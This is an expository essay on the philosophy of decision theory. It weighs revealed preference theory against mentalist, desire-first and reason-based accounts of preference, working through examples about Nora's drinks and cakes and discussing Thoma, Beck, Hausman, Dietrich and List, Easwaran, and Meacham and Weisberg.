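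Suppose coffee costs $1 and biscuits cost $2, and Nora buys two cups and four biscuits for $10. The next week the prices swap, and she buys four cups and two biscuits, again for $10. Each bundle would have cost only $8 in the week she bought the other, so she has revealed a strict preference for each bundle over the other. No utility function that rises with every cup and biscuit fits these purchases.

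Now suppose instead that she bought six cups and two biscuits in the first week, for $10, and two cups and four biscuits in the second, for $8. The second bundle would also have cost $10 in the first week, so she revealed a preference for the first. In the second week the first bundle would have cost $14, more than she spent, so that purchase reveals nothing to the contrary. Afriat's method turns the two purchases into a utility function. If c is the number of cups and b the number of biscuits, one function that works is

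U(c, b) = the smaller of c + 2b − 9 and 2c + b − 8.

The first bundle scores 1 and the second scores 0. No bundle that costs $10 or less at the first week's prices scores more than 1, and none that costs $8 or less at the second week's prices scores more than 0, so each week she bought the best bundle she could afford. The weights on cups and biscuits are the prices. If we replace the 8 with 13, the function fits just as well, but the gap between the bundles grows from 1 to 6, so the size of the gap doesn't show how much more she wants the first bundle.

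The test also needs the assumption that more is better. As Dziewulski and colleagues point out, any list of purchases, including the inconsistent one above, fits a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles. Nora's purchases alone cannot rule out that she is such a shopper.

An economist can use these tools without believing that preferences are choices. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) distinguishes between the research programme that Samuelson began, the claim that economists should use only choices as evidence, and the claim that preferences in economics just are patterns of choice. Only the last conflicts with mentalism, the view that these preferences are mental states that explain choices. That claim is about a technical term, so an economist who accepts it can still say that she prefers red wine to white and mean something about her state of mind.

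### Why leave the mind out

Samuelson wanted to rid economics of quantities that nobody could observe. Recent defenders have a different motive, which Thoma (2021) explains in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of obligation or after long deliberation, and psychologists disagree about how these processes work. Researchers have also successfully applied decision theory to rats, pigeons and monkeys, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. If preferences are patterns of choice, one theory covers all these choosers, provided they respond consistently to what they believe or register about their options.

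On this view, preferences no longer seem to explain choices. If "Nora prefers coffee" means that she chooses coffee, it can't explain why she chose it. The economist Ian Little answered in 1949 that a map of England explains the terrain, even though the map-maker had only the terrain to work from. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, similarly argues that one can explain a choice by fitting it into a wider pattern. But most philosophers want an explanation of an action to give the beliefs and desires that caused it and made it reasonable, and they think that only mental preferences can supply the desires. Thoma argues that mental preferences do not supply them either.

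### Coffee one day and tea the next

Thoma drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, although both are in the house each day. Her flatmate can easily explain this. Thoma had coffee on the first day because she prefers the taste. On the second day she had an important meeting, wanted to stay calm, and believed that tea would make her less nervous than coffee would.

Suppose the flatmate builds a decision-theoretic model. If its outcomes are "Johanna drinks coffee" and "Johanna drinks tea", she has chosen each over the other. He can't explain this by indifference, because he knows that on both mornings she would have chosen the same drink even if she had needed to go and look for it. (Savage tested for indifference in a similar way, with a small bonus instead of a small nuisance.) Unless her preferences changed overnight or she acted against them, the flatmate has to describe the outcomes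 in more detail, distinguishing coffee before a meeting from coffee on a quiet day. To cover further mornings, he will have to add how good the coffee is, whether the milk is running low, whether she is late, and whether she wants to impress a tea drinker who is around.

The model's preferences are therefore fine-grained, meaning their objects include every circumstance that could affect her choice in the situations he wants to cover. The attitudes in his original explanation are coarse-grained. Tasting coffee can be part of many different mornings, so her preference for the taste helps explain her choices on many of them. A preference for one fully described morning over another explains much less. Thoma imagines a child who swaps one picture card for another. If we describe both cards completely and add that the child preferred the outcome with the new one, we still don't know whether she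 took it because it was prettier, because it completed a set, or as a bluff.

A mentalist could reply that fine-grained preferences help us infer the coarse-grained attitudes. If Thoma prefers tea on exactly the days when she has meetings, she probably wants to stay calm for them. But her choices show the same pattern, so we can draw this conclusion without treating the preferences as mental. Her choices would differ from her mental preferences only if she acted against those preferences, and then those preferences wouldn't explain what she did.

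Thoma also doubts that people usually have fine-grained attitudes. Half asleep on an ordinary morning, she thinks of delicious coffee and makes some. She does not form an attitude to having coffee on a day with no meeting, when she is not late and there is enough left for her flatmate. Yet her choices are consistent at that level of detail, since she would have made tea if there had been a meeting. Many psychologists believe that feelings about a single feature of an option can lead directly to a choice. In a model called decision field theory, a person's attention shifts at random between features, and she evaluates them one at a time. She chooses once the running total of her evaluations reaches a threshold, which may happen before she has considered everything that matters to her. Learning or evolution could keep the resulting choices mostly consistent.

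Something in Thoma must still block the impulse to make coffee on the day of a meeting, and a mentalist could call this unconscious weighing. She is willing to accept the label, but she objects that the weighing may lead straight to a choice, and that adding a fine-grained attitude between the two explains nothing further. This is the weakest part of her case, since it rests on parsimony, and evidence about how brains produce choices could overturn it.

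A person also does not need such attitudes to choose intentionally or rationally. Coffee takes longer to make than tea, so Thoma will leave the house five minutes later if she has coffee. The model has to include this delay because it would change her choice on some mornings, but she did not intend to leave later. If her liking for the taste outweighs her worries about caffeine, drinking the coffee best serves her desires on balance, whether or not she ever compared the two. A theory that applied only to people with fine-grained attitudes would leave out many sensible choices.

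The argument extends to utility. If utilities are a convenient way of representing preferences, as some theorists think, then a behavioural reading of preference applies to utilities too. Thoma's doubts also apply if utilities measure how strongly an agent desires things, as others believe, because the utilities in the flatmate's model are assigned to the same detailed outcomes as the preferences. She leaves open the possibility that people have graded desires for less specific things, such as tasting coffee.

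### What lies beneath the model

If Thoma is right, a representation theorem takes patterns of choice as its input and leaves out the attitudes that produce them. Even if people do form fine-grained preferences, she assumes that they do so at least partly by weighing coarse-grained attitudes. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that attitudes to an outcome's properties completely explain these preferences. On either assumption, the preferences in the theorems are not the most basic conative state.

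The coarse-grained attitudes may be desires or preferences. The flatmate cites a preference for one taste over another on the first morning, and a desire to stay calm on the second. A preference-first theorist can therefore say that the basic states are coarse-grained preferences. But she can no longer appeal to the theorems, because these preferences do not form the ranking that the axioms require. For example, someone may prefer the taste of coffee to that of tea and prefer being calm to being nervous, but these two preferences do not determine which drink to have before a meeting.

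Jeffrey's theory might seem to offer a way out, since it ranks propositions as simple as "I drink coffee". Thoma holds that such a ranking still differs from the attitudes in everyday explanations, and an example can show why. Suppose that on a quiet day coffee has a desirability of 1 for her and tea 0.7, while before a meeting coffee has 0.2 and tea 0.6. Let m be her credence that she has a meeting today, which does not depend on what she drinks. Averaging over the two kinds of day gives

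Des(I drink coffee) = 1 − 0.8m and Des(I drink tea) = 0.7 − 0.1m.

Coffee ranks above tea when m is below 3/7, and below tea when m is higher. So remembering a meeting can reverse the ranking without changing her tastes, as news of the fresh pot did for Nora.

### Replies from the mentalists

One long-standing objection to the behavioural interpretation is that a choice cannot cause or justify itself. Some behaviourists accept this. The economist Ken Binmore calls it a fallacy to think that people choose things because they prefer them, since on his view we call something preferred because people choose it. Thoma can accept the objection too, because she thinks that coarse-grained attitudes cause and justify choices. Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, argues instead that behavioural preferences are dispositions and that dispositions can be causes. Her example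 is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which two groups occupy a grid and each resident moves if too few neighbours belong to their own group. If the groups are roughly equal in size, segregation emerges when everyone requires more than about a third of their neighbours to be similar. The residents' tendency to move explains the segregation, whatever thoughts or feelings lie behind that tendency. But the tendency does not give residents a reason to move, so Vredenburgh's argument answers only the causal half of the objection.

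Beck doubts even the causal half. On a common account, one thing causes another if changing the first, and nothing else, would change the second. Suppose Nora chooses coffee over tea, and also a 50 percent chance of coffee over a 50 percent chance of tea. If somebody jogs her hand so that she picks up the tea, she will still choose the chance of coffee. To change both choices, we would have to change whatever in her produces them. A defender of dispositions can agree and say that this is what changing a disposition involves. Beck replies that the defender's view then hardly differs from functionalism about preferences.

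Another objection is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado, we should not conclude that she prefers eating wasabi. Thoma (2020) responds in *In defence of revealed preference theory* by accepting a limited mentalism about options. The theorist describes the options as the agent believes them to be, and includes any feature that would change her choice if she believed it to be absent. On this description, Sam chose avocado. Beck objects that these are exactly the features that matter to the agent's motives, so Thoma has only renamed information about motives. Thoma could answer that we can discover which features change a choice by varying them, without any view about why they do. Her concession is still large, since an observer can no longer tell what Sam chose just by watching her.

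Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, makes this point against defining preferences by hypothetical choice. When we say what Nora would choose if she believed that coffee and tea were on offer, we attribute to her a disposition that depends on a belief, and he counts such a disposition as a mental preference. He adds that many preferences concern things nobody can choose. A voter picks a candidate because of whom she wants to win, but she cannot choose the winner. Her past votes help us predict her next one only if they are evidence of what she wants from a government.

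Hausman also thinks that Thoma asks too much of mental preferences. No one has attitudes to completely described mornings, but the flatmate's record of her choices is no more detailed. The flatmate has seen her have coffee once and tea once, and he will be surprised when a sore throat leads her to have tea on a quiet day. Both the mental and the behavioural interpretations idealise, and for a particular purpose it may be enough to distinguish days with meetings from days without. This weakens Thoma's claim that only the behavioural interpretation fits ordinary choosers. However, Hausman accepts an argument by Francesco Guala, who takes preferences to be belief-dependent dispositions that different mechanisms can underlie. Hausman agrees that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in this sense, and he now offers his own account as one of human preferences only.

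Beck argues that half-asleep coffee drinkers have mental preferences too. Functionalists can take the causal role of a preference from economics rather than from everyday talk about desire. They can then identify Thoma's preference with the whole mechanism that leads her to choose coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings, however little of it is conscious. Attributing this preference to her is a claim about what causes her choices. If we had watched her only on quiet days, a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea would fit every choice we saw, but it would misdescribe the mechanism. A behaviourist who appeals to hypothetical choices can also reject that function, since Thoma would have chosen tea before a meeting. But the behaviourist cannot say, as Beck can, that the function is wrong about what is inside Thoma.

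Beck's proposal may save the claim that decision-theoretic preferences are mental states, but it does not make them more basic than desires. The mechanism he calls a preference includes Thoma's liking for the taste of coffee and her wish to stay calm, and it produces the right choice only because it takes account of both.

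## The case for taking desires as basic

Thoma's liking for the taste of coffee and her wish to stay calm each have a single object, and each can be stronger or weaker. On the desire-first view, all preferences come from comparing states like these. *Desires and Preferences* (2007), a philosophy blog post, gives a notation for this. If |X| is the weight of an agent's desire for X, the agent should prefer X to Y exactly when |X| is greater than |Y|.

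The post leans towards the view that a preference is just the fact that one desire outweighs another. One reader suggested a looser connection, in which people infer their preferences from their desires and sometimes do it badly. They could then end up with cyclic preferences, just as someone could believe that Alan is taller than Bill, Bill taller than Claire and Claire taller than Alan, although no three people have such heights. The stricter view rules out cyclic preferences, while the looser one treats them as mistakes. Both views make desires more basic, because desires constitute preferences on the first and cause them on the second.

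### Reasons to start from desires

People usually explain what someone does or favours by what she wants and believes. Phillips-Brown (2021), in *What does decision theory have to do with wanting?*, describes two people who care only about how many lives a donation will save. One thinks a certain charity is very likely effective, and the other is sure it is a scam, so only the first wants the donor to choose it. Their shared desire and different beliefs explain the disagreement. But as with Franz's trip to Starbucks, the explanation works equally well if we replace the desire with a preference, in this case for saving more lives over fewer, so the example does not show that the underlying attitudes have a single object.

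The desire-first view has a clearer advantage in explaining why a preference holds. If Nora prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, she almost certainly prefers coffee to water. If preferences reflect strengths of desire, the third preference follows from the other two, because "greater than" is transitive. A preference-first theorist has to add transitivity as a requirement of rationality and explain in some other way why people mostly comply with it.

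Changes of taste also suggest that desires are basic. If a bad cup of coffee makes Nora ill, she will probably rank coffee lower against tea, lemonade, water and drinks she has never compared it with. A weaker desire for coffee would explain all these changes. On the preference-first view, many preferences have changed at once, which leaves the question of why they changed together. A preference-first theorist could say that a single mechanism updates them all. But if that mechanism tracks how good coffee is, it is hard to tell apart from a desire for coffee. The argument depends on people's preferences actually changing together, and if they shifted one pair at a time, that would be evidence against separate desires.

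The view also fits the common philosophical picture of belief and desire as a pair. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in their *Introduction* to a volume of essays on desire, describe the two states as having opposite directions of fit. When a belief doesn't match the world, the belief should change, but when a desire doesn't match the world, the world should change. Both states come in degrees, and they can have the same object, as when Nora believes that she will get coffee and wants to get it. Preferences fit this picture less neatly. Getting water would frustrate Nora's desire for coffee, but it is unclear whether the world would then match her preference for coffee over tea.

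Still, a preference-first theorist can pair preference with comparative confidence, such as Nora's being more confident of rain than of snow. Lauria and Deonna also complain that philosophers since Hume have mostly assumed, with little detailed defence, that desire is essentially a state that moves us to act. Uriah Kriegel, in *Conative Phenomenology*, suggests that this account reflects the theorists' aim of explaining behaviour. When he instead describes how the will appears in consciousness, he finds decision more fundamental than desire. In his example, Jimmy wants a piece of Bolivian cake but has three weeks to get ready for the beach. His desire presents eating the cake as good unless something overrides it, while his decision to eat it has no such proviso. So the familiarity of the belief–desire pair is weak evidence about which conative states are basic.

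### How preferences could arise from properties

If people rarely have ready-made attitudes to whole outcomes, as Thoma argues, a desire-first theorist has to explain how people come to rank outcomes when they do. Pettit (1991) argued in *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology* that we want outcomes because of the properties we think they have, and that decision theory leaves out this structure of desire. Nora wants this cup of coffee because it is hot and bitter and will wake her up. Decision theory assigns utilities to the cup, or to gambles on getting it, but not to being hot or bitter.

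Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?!*, formally model how preferences depend on properties. At any time, only some properties of the alternatives matter to an agent in forming her preferences, and these make up her motivational state. A weighing relation ranks combinations of properties. She prefers one alternative to another when its combination of the properties that currently matter to her ranks higher.

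In their example, an agent chooses among four cakes that differ in whether they are sweet and whether they are healthy. Suppose the agent is Nora, and the chocolate cake is sweet and unhealthy, the oat cake healthy but not sweet, the fruit cake both, and the stale cake neither. Her weighing relation ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy", then "sweet", then no properties.

| What matters to Nora | Her ranking of the cakes |
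|---|---|
| Sweetness | Fruit and chocolate level, then oat and stale level |
| Health | Fruit and oat level, then chocolate and stale level |
| Both | Fruit, oat, chocolate, stale |
| Neither | All four level |

When only sweetness matters to her, we compare "sweet" for the chocolate cake with an empty list for the oat cake, so she prefers the chocolate. If health begins to matter as well, we compare "sweet" with "healthy", and she prefers the oat cake. Her preference has reversed, although her weighing relation and her beliefs about both cakes have stayed the same. In the earlier station café case, by contrast, news of a fresh pot changed how Nora ranked her orders but not her tastes.

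Dietrich and List doubt that every change of preference can be treated as a change of belief by describing the options more finely, as an economist might try to do with the cakes. A man fighting an alcohol addiction may stay out of a bar because he predicts that he would find the wine tempting once inside. He expects his preferences to change and wants to prevent it. If preferences changed only in response to new information, he would have no reason to restrict his own choices in this way.

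The model rests on two axioms. First, an agent is indifferent between alternatives that share all the properties that matter to her. Second, if a new property begins to matter and neither of two alternatives has it, her preference between those two stays the same. For example, starting to care whether a restaurant serves Bordeaux should not affect how Nora ranks two restaurants without wine. Dietrich and List prove that an agent's rankings in all her possible motivational states satisfy both axioms if and only if one weighing relation generates them all. The proof assumes that if two sets of properties could each be what matters to her, so could the set of properties they share.

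Apparent counterexamples to the second axiom are easy to find. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, imagine a diner who prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant that serves no alcohol. When he starts to think about Bordeaux, his attitude to food becomes more sophisticated and his preference reverses, though neither place serves wine. They reply that a second property, the sophistication of the food, must have begun to matter too. This is plausible here, but a theorist who could always add another property would never have to give up the axiom. The model makes predictions only if we also limit what can matter or how it can matter. For instance, if at most three properties can matter to an agent at once, she can sort alternatives into at most eight levels, one for each combination of the three. Someone who strictly ranked nine cakes would refute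 that hypothesis.

The model only partly supports the desire-first view. If Dietrich and List are right, preferences between whole outcomes depend on attitudes to properties, so these preferences are not the most basic conative states. But the weighing relation also compares combinations of properties, and Dietrich and List leave open whether it consists of dispositions to prefer some combinations to others or of judgements about which are better. A preference-first theorist could choose the first interpretation and say that preferences between combinations of properties are the basic ones.

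To answer this, a desire-first theorist has to derive the weighing relation from graded desires. This is easy in the cake example. If health has a weight of 2 and sweetness a weight of 1, adding up the weights of the properties that currently matter gives the four combinations scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which puts them in the right order. Simple addition won't always work, because the value of one property can depend on another, as when sweetness improves a cake but may ruin a soup. Dietrich and List allow for this in their general model, and a desire-first theorist can too, by assigning weights to combinations of properties.

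Another of their examples is harder for her. A buyer can choose among three cars: a Hummer that is fast and big, a Beetle that is fast and green, and a hybrid that is big and green. When he cares about speed and size, he ranks the Beetle above the hybrid, so speed outweighs size. When he cares about size and greenness, he ranks the Hummer above the Beetle, so size outweighs greenness. When he cares about speed and greenness, he ranks the hybrid above the Hummer, so greenness outweighs speed. His ranking is transitive in every motivational state, but no fixed weights could produce all three rankings.

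The cycle depends on some cars being missing from the market. If there were also a car that was only fast, one that was only big and one that was only green, the buyer would have to rank them against each other when all three properties mattered, and his ranking would make his weighing relation transitive. A desire-first theorist could say that the buyer, as described, lacks settled desires for the three properties and would form them if he saw more cars. Whether real buyers are like him is an empirical question.

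Other models of reasons start with graded attitudes. Osherson and Weinstein (2012), in *Quantified preference logic*, represent each reason for a preference by a utility scale. In their example, you are choosing between dinner with Barack Obama alone and dinner with Obama and Mitt Romney, and you care about lively conversation and influencing policy. Dinner with both would be livelier but would give you less chance to influence policy. Whether you prefer dinner with Obama alone depends on how the two scales combine. This is closer to what the desire-first view needs, but Osherson and Weinstein build graded scales into the model, so the model's success would not show that people's minds contain them.

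### Deriving norms on preference

People often take the rule to maximise expected utility as advice to work out how much they want each outcome and how likely it is, and to choose accordingly. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, points out that the rule cannot be advice on the orthodox interpretation of representation theorems. If credences and utilities are just patterns in preferences, an agent who has them cannot break the rule. Easwaran instead takes credences and the values of outcomes as given, and derives what an agent ought to prefer.

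Like Savage, he treats an act as a function from states to outcomes. He assumes that the agent orders the outcomes, and his first norm is dominance, on which she ought to prefer one act to another if it gives a better outcome in every state. Suppose a coin toss determines what Nora drinks, and she ranks the drinks, from best to worst, as coffee, tea, lemonade, water. She ought to prefer an act that gives coffee on heads and tea on tails to one that gives tea on heads and lemonade on tails. Dominance requires no probabilities, but it leaves most pairs of acts unranked. Suppose one act gives coffee on heads and lemonade on tails, and another gives water on heads and tea on tails. The first is better on heads and the second on tails, so neither dominates.

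Easwaran fills these gaps with rules about indifference. If an agent ought to prefer A to B, and ought to be indifferent between B and C, then she ought to prefer A to C. Under another rule, she ought to be indifferent between two acts that differ only by swapping outcomes between equally probable states. If heads and tails are equally likely, it should not matter to Nora which one brings tea and which brings water. The second act is therefore as good as one that gives tea on heads and water on tails. The first act dominates that swapped act, since coffee is better than tea and lemonade is better than water. So she ought to prefer the first act to the second.

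Matching states does not settle whether Nora should take tea for certain or an even gamble between coffee and water, so Easwaran also compares differences between outcomes. Suppose the step from water to lemonade is as large as the step from lemonade to coffee. The gamble gives coffee on heads and water on tails. Replacing the coffee with lemonade makes the outcome on heads one step worse, and replacing the water with lemonade makes the outcome on tails one step better. According to the trade-off rule, these equally probable changes cancel out, so Nora ought to be indifferent between the gamble and lemonade for certain. Tea is better than lemonade however the coin lands, so she ought to prefer tea to the gamble.

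Ramsey infers from Nora's indifference that lemonade is halfway between coffee and water in value. Easwaran reasons in the opposite direction, starting with lemonade's halfway value and concluding that she ought to be indifferent.

Easwaran proves that dominance and the trade-off rule yield every strict preference that expected utility theory requires between acts defined on the same states. The proof assumes numerical values and probabilities, limits on how good or bad the acts' outcomes can be, and events that can be divided into less probable ones. He also proves that, under similar conditions, his rules never conflict. He derives the requirement that preferences be transitive, which Savage had to assume. He also doesn't need agents to have preferences over the vast range of acts in the theory, many of them impossible, because his norms concern what agents ought to prefer if they considered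 those acts.

The rules also rank some acts that expected utility theory cannot compare. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ units of utility if this takes n tosses. The game's expected utility is infinite, and it remains infinite if we include a separate toss that adds 3 units on heads and subtracts 1 on tails. But if we move 1.5 units from heads to tails, the extra toss adds 1.5 on heads and 0.5 on tails, so the player ought to prefer the game that includes it.

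Much of the argument depends on the trade-off rule. Someone who cares more about improving the worst outcome than the best will deny that a gain and an equally large, equally probable loss always cancel out. Many people's choices in Allais's problem seem to reflect this kind of caution. Easwaran suspects that a narrower trade-off rule would suit cautious agents, and he thinks it is an advantage of his approach that one could replace this rule and keep the rest. But the construction will not persuade someone who already doubts expected utility because it rules out this kind of caution.

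The construction establishes an order of justification. If credences and values come first, we can use them to justify norms on preference. It doesn't follow that minds contain values before they contain preferences. Easwaran calls the initial ordering of outcomes a "basic preference relation". He also leaves open what in an agent's psychology makes one difference in value equal to another, and allows that the answer might lead back to a representation theorem. He recommends treating credence and utility as psychological states that do not depend on preferences among acts, but says his formal results do not require this.

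Easwaran's case is stronger for credence than for utility. He can appeal to Joyce's argument that credences that violate the probability axioms are further from the truth, whatever happens, than some credences that obey them. This argument does not derive credences from preferences among acts. For utility, he says only that there may be similar arguments.

### Comparison, zero and incomparable options

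A comparison can hold because of facts that are not comparative. Alan is taller than Bill because Alan has one height and Bill has another. Similarly, Nora could want coffee more than tea because she has two desires, each with its own strength, and her desire for coffee is stronger. So the desire-first view need not explain preferences by preferences, even though "Nora wants coffee more than tea" is itself a comparison.

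This reply works only if there is more to the strength of a desire than which desire wins. Ordinary experience suggests there is. Even when nothing else is on offer, a strong desire for coffee may keep Nora thinking about it and lead her to walk a long way in the rain. These effects are evidence of strength, though a preference-first theorist can describe the walk as a preference for coffee and wet shoes over neither. The fact that desires come in degrees does not settle which is more basic, because preferences can also come in degrees. Lara Buchak has suggested that an agent's utility function might correspond to a "real mental state", which preferences only help us discover. The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood, who quotes her, instead uses "utility function" for a measure of how strongly an agent *prefers* some prospects to others.

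A scale of desire also needs a zero point between wanting and aversion. Phillips-Brown imagines that a kidnapper forces you either to shoot one of two people or to let both be shot. You prefer to shoot one, but you don't want to. A deeply depressed person may likewise want nothing and still prefer some things to others. You may also want something that isn't your first choice, such as going to a ramen shop for dinner when you want to go to a pizzeria even more. Phillips-Brown concludes that we want what we consider good enough, meaning that its expected value reaches some threshold.

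Shooting one person would count as good under Jeffrey's definition, as Nora's sprained ankle does, because it ranks above the tautology. Conflicting desires are another problem for the definition. Phillips-Brown describes a parent who wants her daughter to take over the family business, to continue a tradition of several generations, and also wants her not to, so that she can find her own way in life. By Jeffrey's averaging formula, a proposition and its negation cannot both rank above the tautology, so the parent could want at most one of the two, though she could want both if the threshold were lower.

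A desire-first theorist can describe these cases directly. The kidnapped person is averse to both options, the depressed person has no positive desires, and the parent has two. The theorist still has to explain what makes an attitude a desire rather than an aversion. The natural answer is that the two have different effects. Nora enjoys the thought of tea and goes to get it, while someone averse to tea dislikes the thought and avoids tea.

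The ordinary use of "want" is not a reliable guide to where the zero between desire and aversion lies. Suppose a friend is driving you to dinner and must turn right for the pizzeria or left for the ramen shop. When he asks which you want, it is no longer true to say that you want to go to the ramen shop, though nothing in your mind has changed. Phillips-Brown infers that what we can truly say someone wants depends partly on who is speaking and why. This is compatible with the desire-first view, since whether we can truly call Alan tall also depends on context, and his height does not. But it means that the threshold for using the word "want" is not the boundary between desire and aversion. Phillips-Brown's account is neutral between the two sides, because his thresholds apply to expected values, and he sets aside whether the underlying states concern one thing, as desires do, or two, as preferences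 do.

Incomparable options are harder for a simple scale. If each option's desirability is a single number, then any two options are either equally desirable or one is more desirable than the other. But Easwaran describes someone who prefers army life in some ways and the priesthood in others, and for whom the two may be too different to compare overall. A preference-first theorist can say that he neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them, but a theorist who identifies each desire with a number can't say this.

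She could reply that desires lie on more than one scale. In another of Easwaran's examples, an agent values money and friends but has no rate of exchange between them. He may be unable to rank gaining another friend against gaining $1,000, and still be unable to if the sum rises to $1,100, although he prefers $1,100 to $1,000. If he had been indifferent at first, the extra $100 would have made him prefer the money. Desires on separate scales explain this pattern, whereas a gap in a preference ranking only records it. But the formula with |X| and |Y| then fails for such options, since neither has a single weight.

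### Urges, likes and value judgements

Scales that differ so much may belong to different kinds of mental state. The philosophers Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley hold a pluralist view of this sort. Another blog post, *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), discusses their paper *Desires*, in which they argue that a desire has a condition as well as an object. Someone may want ice cream later if he still feels like it. If he no longer feels like it, going without does not frustrate his desire. The desire lapses, like a bet that is called off because its condition was not met. An ordinary desire has a trivial condition that always holds.

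They also think that a conditional desire implies a preference, but not the reverse. If Nora wants chocolate on condition that she craves it, she prefers craving it and eating it to craving it and going without. But she could have that preference without even a conditional desire for chocolate. When the post's author asked what more a desire requires, Bradley answered in a comment that it takes something "warmer", with more pull, such as an urge. He added that preferences can result from urges, aversions, likes, value judgements and many other things, and that these are the fundamental states.

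Pluralism conflicts with the preference-first view, but it only partly supports the desire-first view. Urges, likes and aversions can each have a single object and vary in strength, so they resemble desires in the broad sense. It is less clear that value judgements are desires. If Nora judges that eating less sugar would be good for her, her judgement may be a belief, and a resulting preference may not rest on any desire.

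Pluralism also raises the question of how such different states combine. Suppose Nora has an urge to eat the chocolate cake, dislikes the oat cake and judges that the oat cake would be better for her. She might form an overall attitude to each cake and then compare the two. In that case, the formula with |X| and |Y| describes a stage between the basic states and her preference. Or she might compare the cakes on one point at a time until she prefers one. Her preference would then arise from urges, likes and judgements without any overall desire for either cake.

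## Does a representation show what is in the agent's mind?

If Nora compares the cakes one point at a time and never forms an overall desire for either, her choices may still be consistent enough to satisfy Savage's axioms. We could then assign utilities to the cakes and use them to predict her choices. The theorem guarantees that these utilities exist, but not that anything in her mind corresponds to them.

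### Which side explains the other

For any agent who satisfies the axioms, there are credences and utilities such that she prefers one act to another if and only if its expected utility is higher. This "if and only if" doesn't settle which side explains the other. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft on Elliott's website, distinguishes two ways to interpret it. Constructivists think that preferences explain the numbers, which merely describe patterns in those preferences. Realists think that the agent has credences independently of her preferences and that they help to cause those preferences. The draft concerns credences, but the same choice arises for utilities and desires. Savage's proof is valid on either interpretation.

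Length raises a similar question. We can find out which of two rods is longer by holding them side by side, and whether two rods together match a third by laying them end to end. If these comparisons are orderly enough, we can assign each rod a number so that longer rods get larger numbers and two joined rods get the sum of their numbers. It doesn't follow that a rod's length consists in how it compares with other rods. Most people would say the rods compare as they do because each has a length of its own.

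Comparativists think instead that the comparisons are the basic facts, so being two metres long consists in matching two one-metre rods laid end to end. They point out that if every length doubled overnight, all the comparisons would stay the same, so lengths separate from the comparisons seem to add nothing. Their opponents reply that separate lengths explain why the comparisons are so orderly, for instance why "longer than" is transitive. Both sides accept the mathematics of measurement, so it cannot settle the dispute.

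Comparisons can sometimes settle ratios of confidence too, as *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, another manuscript on Elliott's website, explains. Suppose Nora is sure that exactly one of four colleagues will make the coffee tomorrow. She considers Bill, Claire and Dan equally likely, and Alan exactly as likely as "Bill or Claire". Alan then gets two shares out of five, so her credence is 2/5 for Alan and 1/5 for each of the others. But if there are only two colleagues, and all we know is that she considers Alan more likely than Bill, credences of 0.6 and 0.4 fit as well as 0.9 and 0.1. A comparativist therefore needs enough comparisons of the right kind. For desire, Nora's ranking of the drinks is like knowing only which rods are longer, and her attitudes to gambles add the kind of information we get by laying rods end to end.

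### The bank machine and Sherlock Holmes

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, show that being representable as an expected utility maximiser is different from being one. Their example is a bank machine, which can be represented as a human teller who never gets tired because it behaves like one, even though it isn't human. They reject the common claims that the theorems establish what credences and utilities are and that the theorems justify the norms of decision theory. In *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, Bradley similarly complains that decision theorists have rarely distinguished measuring beliefs and desires from justifying claims about them.

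Meacham and Weisberg also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now attaches a high utility to putting Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, but he still prefers, and chooses, the acts that keep her safe. Savage's theorem assigns him the same numbers as before the injury, but they no longer describe his mind.

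One could object that nobody could have such a mind. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this objection relies on an assumption that is not part of the theorem, about how preferences are connected with beliefs and desires. Whether the assumption is true depends partly on what desire is. If desiring something is just being disposed to bring it about, it is hard to see how Holmes could desire Irene's danger. If desire also involves pleasure and attention, he could desire it in the sense that he delights in the thought of it and keeps coming back to it. So the case shows that we cannot tell what Holmes wants from the theorem alone, but it will not persuade someone who already has a purely action-based theory of desire.

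To learn about minds from the theorem, we therefore have to add a premise that connects its numbers to credences and utilities. Meacham and Weisberg work through five versions of this premise. They argue that the evidence does not support it as an empirical claim, and that if it is a definition, the numbers may have nothing to do with the beliefs and desires we wanted to understand.

On the *actual* version, people's preferences satisfy the axioms, and the numbers describe their credences and utilities. Preferences would then settle how strongly people believe and desire things. But beliefs and desires also interact with fear, anger, memory and perception. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off a desk. The actual version also implies that everyone maximises expected utility, yet many shoppers will drive across town to save $10 on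 $50 of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer. Perhaps they enjoy a bargain more when the discount is proportionally larger. But Meacham and Weisberg argue that if we count every impulse and bias as part of utility, utility becomes whatever is left of preference after we take out belief. Advising people to maximise expected utility would also be pointless, since nobody could fail to.

On the *approximate* version, people only come close to satisfying the axioms, and the numbers only come close to describing them. Scientists often use such approximations, but Meacham and Weisberg point out that some rival theories predict choices better at the same level of abstraction. One is cumulative prospect theory, in which people weight probabilities unevenly and treat losses differently from gains. We also learn little from the approximation. We already knew that people tend to stake more on what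 they are more confident of. Expected utility theory adds that the value they will stake rises in proportion to their confidence, and experiments suggest that this is false.

On the *counterfactual* version, the numbers would describe a person's mind if her preferences did satisfy the axioms. There is no evidence for or against this, because nobody has studied such a person. She might have reached her preferences by some other rule, or without having degrees of belief that correspond to numbers. Meacham and Weisberg compare this to the claim that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires. Perfect utilitarians might have none, but they might instead have iron wills or be close friends with everybody. We also can't use the counterfactual version to learn about the desires of actual people, who violate the axioms.

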